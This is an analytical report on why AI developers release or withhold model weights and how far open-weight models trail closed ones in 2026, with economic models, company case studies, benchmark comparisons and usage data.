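Habibi and Jamison and Yu both treat outsiders mainly as a source of improvements, but outsiders are also customers who might switch to another supplier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this risk in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a theoretical model of three companies. An established developer supplies an AI model, a second company adapts it for an application, and a new developer later arrives with a competing AI model.

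Openness makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, so the application company uses it more. But published tools and technical details also make it easier to move to the newcomer's model. Experience works the other way. The more the application company uses the first model, the better it gets at adapting that model, and in the basic version of the theory this skill is useless with any other. The customer stays if

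*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is the effort it put into adapting the first model, *k* is how much it learned from that effort, and *η* is how open the first developer was. In words, the advantage of experience has to be at least as large as the help that openness gives the newcomer.

The developer can charge a high or a low fee and choose any level of openness up to a maximum. Xu and colleagues find three possible strategies, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Putting the values from one of their examples into their formulas gives the following results.

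| Strength of learning, *k* | Best strategy | Initial fee | Initial openness (maximum 1.5) | What the customer does later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | Stays |

Openness falls and then rises as customers' learning from using the model gets stronger. When they learn little, keeping them is expensive, so the developer opens fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets them go. When learning is stronger, keeping them is worthwhile, so the developer restricts openness. When it is stronger still, a low fee gets customers to use the model so much that their experience keeps them there, and the developer can be open again.

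Xu and colleagues call this problem the "openness trap". Suppose a government requires full openness in the last row of the table. Openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough to make the customer switch to the newcomer's model later. The developer no longer has a reason to charge a low fee, so it raises the fee to 2.5. The customer's initial effort on adapting the model drops from 5.4 to 3.1, while its later effort rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, counting users' benefits and all three companies' profits, falls by about 3%. The trap doesn't occur in the middle row, because the fee is already high and the rule only makes the model easier to adapt.

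Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. If a government pays part of the customer's fee, a developer that would have chosen the low fee may switch to the high one and restrict openness. The customer can then pay more even after the subsidy.

Xu and colleagues show that the trap can disappear when customers can transfer their experience to another model. Since many tools now work with several companies' models, the trap may be uncommon. They also assume that the developer controls the price of using its model even when it is fully open. This is plausible for a company that publishes good documentation and tools but runs the model itself. Once anyone may host the weights, customers would respond to a high fee by moving to a cheaper host, and the Harvest strategy would earn very little. The theory therefore applies better to partial openness than to the release of weights under a permissive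 licence.

### What a legal exemption adds

A law can make it more expensive to keep weights closed. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its disclosure and documentation requirements (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*). For a developer that would otherwise have to meet them, the savings are an extra reason to release.

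Qiu and colleagues model two companies, a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that fine-tunes it. A regulator sets a threshold for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a developer below it pays a penalty. The penalty represents the cost of complying with the rules, so meeting the threshold works like an exemption. The two companies share the revenue from the fine-tuned model. Greater openness reduces the developer's share, but it improves the developer's reputation and shifts the cost of running the model to the specialist.

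The developer is indifferent between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when the penalty *p* is

*p* = *θ*(*δa*₁ + *a*₀ − *εa*₁ − *ca*₁)

The threshold *θ* runs from 0 to 1, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning. The first two terms in the brackets are the developer's losses from opening fully, which are its share *δ* of the revenue and the cost of preparing the release. The last two are the gain in reputation and the saving on running costs. Opening is worthwhile if the penalty is larger than *p*.

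For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the developer's revenue share is one half, and fine-tuning adds very little. Suppose also that *ε* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01, as in one of Qiu and colleagues' illustrations. The developer of a model with a performance of 1 will then open it only if the penalty is at least 0.67. If the model's performance is 5, the penalty has to be at least 3.35. An exemption of fixed value can therefore be large enough to change the decision of a weak model's developer but too small to change that of a strong model's developer.

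The rule's effect also depends on how well the model performs at the start. If the model is weak, a suitable penalty can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model so much that there is more revenue to share. If the model is already strong and the rule leads the developer to open it, the rule mostly transfers money from the developer to the specialist, who then improves the model further. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off. In extreme cases, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

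Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers and any safety risks from release, so their results cannot show where a regulator should set the threshold. They also treat openness as a single scale, while the Act's exemption depends on how the developer makes money and, as they note, excludes open-source products that developers monetise. A chip maker that gives away a model to sell more chips may have a good claim to the exemption, but a developer that publishes weights and charges for its own hosted version could have a weaker one.

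## Who has released weights, and why have some stopped?

Companies that earn their money from chips, cloud computing or advertising should find it easier to give weights away than companies that sell access to models. This has mostly been true, but OpenAI and Meta have each changed their approach more than once, and many companies now release some models and keep others closed. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in 2026, 51% were open in some form.

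### OpenAI's early doubts

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with nothing to sell, but one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, already expected it to become less open. He explained why in a 2016 email, which OpenAI published in March 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk. Sutskever worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes far more capable very quickly. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Until then, he wanted to share everything because this would help OpenAI recruit researchers.

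OpenAI therefore had a safety argument for closing before it had a commercial interest in doing so. But the email also describes openness as a way to recruit, and a company needs less help recruiting once it is famous.

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. It withheld GPT-2 the next year, citing fears of spam and offensive text, but released it nine months later. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, and it did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. By then it was selling access to its models, so it had both safety and financial reasons to keep the best ones closed.

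OpenAI's return to open weights probably had more to do with competition. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private. A free model clearly weaker than the flagship takes few customers from it and gives developers who want open weights an alternative to DeepSeek.

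### Meta's reversals

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg pointed out, correctly at the time, that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue. But Llama 4 fell short of expectations in April 2025, as NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* recounts, and Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model announced in that family. Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on a new AI laboratory under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI.

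The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights. Wang later gave safety as the reason. He told Bloomberg that early training had triggered "some high risk areas", particularly biological risk, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, partly supports him. Meta's tests could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially help someone cause chemical or biological harm. Meta therefore trained it to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect users who kept trying. These protections depend heavily on Meta running the model itself.

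However, the same report weakens the case that closing Muse Spark prevented much additional harm. Meta also tested three open-source models, which it did not name, on the obstacles that usually stop people from making such weapons. One of them did about as well as Muse Spark:

| Type of obstacle | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
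| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Withholding a model removes less risk than its rating alone would suggest if anyone can already download one with similar abilities. But the comparison here covers only three scores, and Muse Spark was ahead on one of them.

At the launch, The Next Web (2026) offered the commercial explanation that Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals, and that publishing the model would have shown them any improvements it had made. Meta's later decision to sell access fits this explanation. But Wang also said at the launch that Meta planned to open future versions, according to crypto.news (2026).

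In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reported that Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a small number of companies or institutions should not control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also wanted to compete with Chinese companies, which led in open-weight models, and he blamed their lead partly on the extra restrictions that American companies face on training data. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) adds that he wanted Washington to ease those restrictions and thought that limiting access to foreign open models would not work.

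Meta launched its new flagship, Muse Wonder, on 12 October and kept it closed. Wang said Meta was "still committed to open source", but the company would not say whether it would open any of the Wonder models (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. It said that it had given the model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

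Meta may have released Muse Spark's weights because it had solved the safety problem in six months, because it now had a better model to sell, or both. The commercial explanation fits the timing better, since Meta released the weights in the same week as the better model.

### Companies that sell something else

Nvidia's Nemotron models help it sell chips, but *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive reason to release them. Nvidia benefits if many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. A few dominant closed developers would be more dangerous to Nvidia because they could afford to replace its chips with their own, as Google already does for much of its work. This may help explain why Nvidia is reportedly spending $26 billion on open models. Nvidia also confirmed in September 2026 that it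 was buying Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights.

IBM releases its small Granite models to support its consulting and software business. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, which it distils from Gemini, but keeps Gemini closed. This mixed policy makes sense because free models can benefit Google's cloud and advertising businesses, but customers will pay for a model as strong as Gemini.

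Xiaomi, which makes phones, household appliances and cars, released an open-weight model called MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026. It has much less to lose from publishing weights than a company that depends on selling access to its models, and a good model of its own could improve its devices. But it could use the model in its devices without publishing the weights, so it probably also wants the reputation that comes with a strong open release.

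Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells a service for fine-tuning models. Publishing the weights of its Inkling model lets customers fine-tune it and take the result elsewhere, which makes the service less risky to adopt. In *Open Weight Durability*, Betker likes this approach but doubts that anyone yet knows whether it can make a profit.

Mistral is a harder case because it sells its models directly. It describes its market as "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a company or government can run and control itself. For these customers, the weights are part of the product. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It released them on 29 October (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*), after three more weeks of training, mainly in coding and cyber defence.

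Mistral says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly. It has not yet had to decide whether to release a model that leads the field. Alongside the weights for Large 4, it published blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts. Investors don't seem to mind the policy, since Mistral raised €3 billion in September, a month before it released the weights.

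### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funded its model training before the models brought in much income. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, because others catch up, and that a company's lasting advantage is its staff and what they learn. He added that publishing their work earns respect, which helps to attract good researchers. Sutskever had made the same point about recruitment in 2016, but Liang, unlike him, did not expect to close later. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and it has since made its licences more permissive.

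Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their models even though they also sell access to them and have no hedge fund or other large business to support them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 and the much larger K3 in July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. RedMonk considers the economics of such start-ups even less certain than those of the closed American companies, which at least control who sells their models.

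The Chinese government may make up some of the difference. According to RedMonk, an $8 billion national investment fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, because China sees open weights as a way to lead in AI by 2030. Artzi agrees that industrial policy is the likely explanation, but warns that outsiders cannot tell how much these companies depend on the state. Open weights also help these companies win customers abroad who would never send their data to a server in China.

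Alibaba, like Google, has a large cloud business and follows a mixed policy. In July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8 and claimed that only Anthropic's Fable 5 was better, but at first it published no benchmark results or weights (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*). It later released a 27-billion-parameter version under a standard open-source licence and the full 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a more restrictive one.

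On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba said smaller open-weight models from the same series would follow soon, but gave no sizes, licence or date. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, although Alibaba had also sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its API in 2025. Releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max was arguably the exception, and Alibaba has gone back to its usual practice of withholding them for its largest models.

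Alibaba had no clear lead to protect. It reported that Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, just above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (75.5), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (75.2) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 (59.6).

Chinese government policy may be another reason. In October, the commerce ministry proposed export limits on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson connect this proposal to recent moves by several companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, to reduce their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

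Alibaba removed training data aimed at improving attack skills from Qwen4-Max, which should have made the weights less dangerous to publish, but it still kept them closed. It also sells access to the model from Singapore and Virginia, so it is not avoiding foreign customers. However, it can switch off foreign access if the rules take effect, while it could never recall published weights. Uncertainty about the rules is therefore a good reason to wait, even for a company that would otherwise have released the model. Outsiders cannot tell from the available evidence whether this uncertainty mattered more to Alibaba than the income from selling access.

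### Tighter licences and longer delays

A company can also protect its income without keeping a model fully closed. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson argues that developers are doing this by tightening their licences and offering new models through an API first.

One of Alderson's examples is Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. The licence for the original K2 already had a similar condition with the same thresholds, and it doesn't affect most users. But RedMonk found that Moonshot made the terms for K3 even more restrictive.

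The clearest change is at Mistral, which released Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in December 2025 but requires anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a hosted service to buy a licence. This targets companies that would otherwise compete with Mistral for customers, and businesses that run the model for their own use are unaffected. Meta and Alibaba set stricter terms for their larger models. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8 have standard open-source licences, while Meta's Muse Spark Open and Alibaba's full Qwen3.8-Max come with commercial restrictions. Small models earn little, so developers don't lose much revenue by releasing them on permissive terms.

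Delaying release also protects income, because the developer is the only seller until the weights come out. RedMonk reports that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Meta released Llama 2 the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release the largest Llama 3.1 model. RedMonk attributes most of today's delays to commercial motives and earlier ones largely to safety reviews.

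DeepSeek, however, has loosened its licences. Alderson cites Meta as a company that had stopped releasing weights altogether, but Meta resumed in August 2026. Developers seem to be placing more conditions on their largest models without abandoning open release.

### Non-profit and public projects

Non-profit and public projects have released weights most consistently, and they also publish what companies rarely do, especially training data. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a volunteer group trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Using donated computing, it released a model with 20 billion parameters in 2022, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

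EleutherAI designed its later Pythia project for research. It consists of 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the group saved 154 copies of each model at different points in training. Researchers can use these copies, along with the published training data and its order, to find out when a model learned a particular fact or skill and which data it had just been trained on, which they could not do with only the finished model.

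The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Olmo 3, from November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters. Ai2 has more money than most such groups. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project it leads, and Nvidia is providing about half. Nvidia's reported $26 billion for open models is about 170 times the $152 million.

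Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public project, in September 2025. They published versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data and methods. They excluded material from websites that had opted out of AI training, even if they had collected it before the owner objected. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

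These projects have the most dependable commitment to openness. They exist to serve research and the public, so they have little reason to stop releasing weights if their models improve. But they are the least likely to build the most capable models, because they work at a much smaller scale. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model and almost 90 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model.

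### Do developers close when they get ahead?

Betker's claim that companies open when they are behind and close when they are ahead gets several cases right and some important ones wrong.

| Decision | Developer's position at the time | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps GPT-3 closed, 2020 | Ahead | Yes |
| Anthropic keeps its first Claude model closed, 2023 | Behind OpenAI | No |
| DeepSeek releases V3 and R1, 2024–25 | Slightly behind | Yes |
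| OpenAI releases gpt-oss, 2025 | Ahead overall, but with no recent open model | Partly |
| Meta closes Muse Spark, April 2026 | Behind and catching up | No |
| Mistral releases Large 4, October 2026 | Behind | Yes |
| Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, November 2026 | Level on one coding test, behind on another | Partly |

Meta is the most important exception, because Betker uses it as an example. He writes that Meta stopped open development when it seemed to be ahead. But Meta was still trying to catch up in April 2026, and even in October Fried described Muse Wonder as a milestone in that effort. A company can charge for a model without leading the world, as long as the model is good enough for some customers to prefer it to the free alternatives. Anthropic, for example, sold access to Claude from the start without having the best model.

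The pattern fits individual models better than companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta now release weaker models than the ones they sell, and each has kept its best model closed. On this reading, a company can publish more and better weights every year and still never release its flagship.

No committed open developer has held a clear lead, so there is also little evidence about what one would do if it did. Alibaba comes closest, but it was only about level with its rivals, had kept flagship models closed before and was facing new export rules. DeepSeek would be a better test, because Liang has said he would stay open and he needs income from the model less than most of his competitors do.

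Safety is difficult to separate from commercial interest as a reason to withhold a model, since a more capable model is usually both more dangerous and more valuable. GPT-2 is one of the few exceptions. OpenAI had no product to protect in early 2019, so its delay is reasonably good evidence that safety concerns alone can affect a release. Muse Spark is weaker evidence, because Meta began selling access to it within three months.

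Cost is a less convincing explanation, because a developer has already spent the money for training when it decides whether to release the weights. High costs do push companies to find revenue for their next model, which may be why start-ups have tightened their licences. But they do not explain why Moonshot released K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, while the much richer Alibaba withheld a model with 2.4 trillion.

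When Meta replaces Muse Wonder, its decision about whether to publish the old model's weights will help show why it kept them closed. If the main reason is income, Meta should be willing to publish them once it has a better model to sell. It should keep them closed even then if the main reason is safety, until it has safeguards that still work after people download the weights.

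## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones?

By late 2026 the best open-weight models could match the best closed ones on some tasks, but none led a broad index of capability. Most estimates that year put the lag at three to seven months. The figure depends on which tests people use, what counts as catching up, and which closed models are available to test.

### From an index score to a lag in months

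The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). We measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first release of a closed model that matched its score and its own release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind, or about five months.

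The gap in points can change while this lag stays almost the same. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it trailed the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, by 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but Kimi K2.6 was still at the level closed models had passed in November. The lag measures how long ago closed models were at the open model's level, not how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier, which could be much longer if closed models have just made a large jump.

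The scores are also uncertain, so Epoch uses a lenient rule. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against Gemini 3 Pro but not against OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag would be counted from 11 December and fall to about 130 days.

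Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months. The average was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

This is weak evidence that closed models were pulling away. The newer average covers only five months, and the gap in points rose only from about 7 to 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 for the newer figure.

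An average over a long period also hides how much the gap varies. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, partly because defenders can use that time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. It had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

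AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

The models did worse on a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

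AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities. It also warns against using them to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, the next strong open model, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models.

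Cyber tests may now understate what open developers can build, because some of them are deliberately limiting their models' cyber skills. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

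### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

The strongest open-weight model in late 2026 was probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 on a new version of its Intelligence Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 (36). Moonshot released the weights about a week later, which cut the gap between the best closed and best downloadable models from 26 points to 12.

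The best closed model's score rose again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is 19 points above K3.1 Pro's October score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), one of the latest measurements of the lag, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

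The overall score hides large differences between tasks, as these results from October show:

| Test | Best closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | Below 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
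| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert reasoning and knowledge) | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |

Someone who mainly needs help at the command line could reasonably call Kimi K3.1 Pro a frontier model, but a physicist could not.

Tencent launched another large open model, Hy4, on 4 November and promised to release the weights within days (Tencent, 2026). Hy4 beat GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on every task in Tencent's own tests and had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. Tencent acknowledged that Hy4 trails the best closed models in areas including research-level mathematics and long coding projects.

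The website Arena compares models by asking users to choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports its rankings for late November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general list with 1,527 points and the highest-placed Chinese model, the older Kimi K3, had 1,488. Under the standard formula for such ratings, users would prefer Gemini's answer only about 56% of the time. The differences were larger for building web pages, where users would choose Claude Fable 5.2 over Kimi K3.1 Pro about 69% of the time and over Hy4 about 73% of the time. These votes measure preference rather than ability, but they suggest that many people would hardly notice the gap in everyday use.

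### Tuning for the tests

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar problems, without making it much better at anything else. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones. If so, Epoch's four-month estimate of the lag is too short.

The new Artificial Analysis index seems to support this. In the previous version, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 3 points. In the new one, 60% of the index uses private questions or answers, and the gap is 12 points. But Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with different or harder ones. The two widest gaps are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which it does not describe as private, so tuning probably explains only part of the change.

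In early November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro's win over GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, among other results. But a model can lead in a field its developer has concentrated on and still be well behind overall.

Scores also depend on how people run the test. Moonshot reported 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, whereas Alibaba reported 59.6% for the same model when launching Qwen4-Max. The amount of computation a model uses matters even more. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting, which costs about $10 per task, but only 35 at its lowest, which costs about $1. A customer who won't pay for the higher setting may get better results from Kimi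 K3.1 Pro.

Trends over several years are especially unreliable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. For example, an old test that most models can pass no longer shows which ones are best.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how extrapolating from a single index can mislead. In June he drew a line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro to be 93 days behind.

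### Models the public cannot use

Epoch can only score models with enough public benchmark results, so its frontier leaves out any better model that a company keeps private. Companies also offer some closed models only to selected customers. OpenAI, for example, limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

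These delays make the true lag longer than the measured one. Suppose an open model appears four months after an equally capable closed one. If the closed developer finished its model three months before releasing it, and the open developer took two weeks to publish its weights, the open developer was six and a half months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this correction should be. It may also change over time, so the measured lag could shrink just because closed developers hold their models back for longer.

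### Lambert's forecast

In March 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that the gap was "more likely to grow than shrink". In *What comes next with open models*, he estimated that open models had always been six to 18 months behind, which is longer than most measurements of the gap. He thought public benchmarks missed many of the closed models' improvements.

Lambert expected distillation to become less effective. For models that carry out long tasks, a stronger model's answers are less valuable than the simulated environments it practised in and the prompts used there. Closed companies can easily hide both. He also expected training to move into fields such as law and healthcare, where much of the material needed is not on the public web. Open developers would struggle to follow because they have smaller budgets and less computing power.

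The lag in months has not clearly grown since then. AISI found a shorter lag on cyber tasks in July than in 2025, and Raschka's December figure of about three months does not exceed Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025. These measurements use different tests, so they cannot rule out a modest increase. The gap in points is better evidence for Lambert's view, since it grew from 12 to 19 within about a month when Claude Fable 5.2 came out. But a single closed release can widen the gap until the next open release, as GPT-5.5 Pro did in April.

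Lambert was better at predicting where the gaps would be. He thought careful use of public code could take open models a long way in coding, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's best result is on a coding test. Its weakest results are in science and expert knowledge. Finance is a partial exception, because Moonshot has done well there although it is also a specialised field.

### Does openness explain the lag?

The most capable models available to the public in 2026 were closed, even if they led open ones by only three months. This doesn't show that openness makes models worse, because companies seem more willing to openly release models that trail their rivals, as Habibi found. We should therefore expect open models to be behind even if openness has no effect on quality. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag could fall to zero without any developer becoming more capable.

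Another possible explanation is that the leading closed developers have more money and computing power. A fair test would compare open and closed developers with similar resources. The closest comparison is between Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max is ahead in Arena's votes on web pages, the two are almost level on the coding test DeepSWE, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Two models are too few to settle the question, but keeping the weights private has not given Alibaba a consistent lead.

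A steady four-month lag also doesn't show how open developers keep up. They might depend on distilling closed models and reading about what worked, in which case they would slow down if the leaders did. Or they might be making the same discoveries independently with fewer chips, and would continue even if the leaders slowed down.

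## Are the most widely used models the open ones?

The answer differs between consumers, developers and businesses, and no single measure covers all three. Consumers mostly use closed models through free apps. Developers use both kinds heavily, and on one popular marketplace open-weight models now process more text than closed ones. Businesses still seem to spend mostly on closed models, although some have moved routine work to open ones.

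### Weekly users

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. OpenAI runs it on closed models, so by this measure the most widely used AI system is closed.

The count gives someone who asks for one recipe a week the same weight as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day. It also leaves out people who use AI without opening a chatbot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model stored on the phone. No company's server records that use, and farmers without a signal could not switch to a closed model that needs an internet connection.

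Few consumers know or care whether the model behind an app is open. Meta's release of Muse Spark's weights, for example, made no difference to anyone who only used its apps. Price and convenience matter more to them, and so far have mostly led them to closed models.

### Nagle and Yue's comparison

OpenRouter gives developers a single API for hundreds of open and closed models, so its records allow a direct comparison of the two. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily figures from May to September 2025 on how many tokens each model processed and what each provider charged. They matched the models to benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and users' ratings from Arena.

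| Open-weight models on OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 20.7% |
| Share of revenue | 4.2% |
| Average price, compared with closed models | 15.7% |
| Score on GPQA (graduate-level science), compared with closed models | 89.6% |
| Score on MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects), compared with closed models | 93.0% |
| Score on LiveCodeBench (coding problems), compared with closed models | 83.3% |

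On average, weighted by usage, open models gave customers about 90% of the measured performance of closed models for about a sixth of the price, but most customers still paid for closed ones. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models brought in about $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, brought in $76,000.

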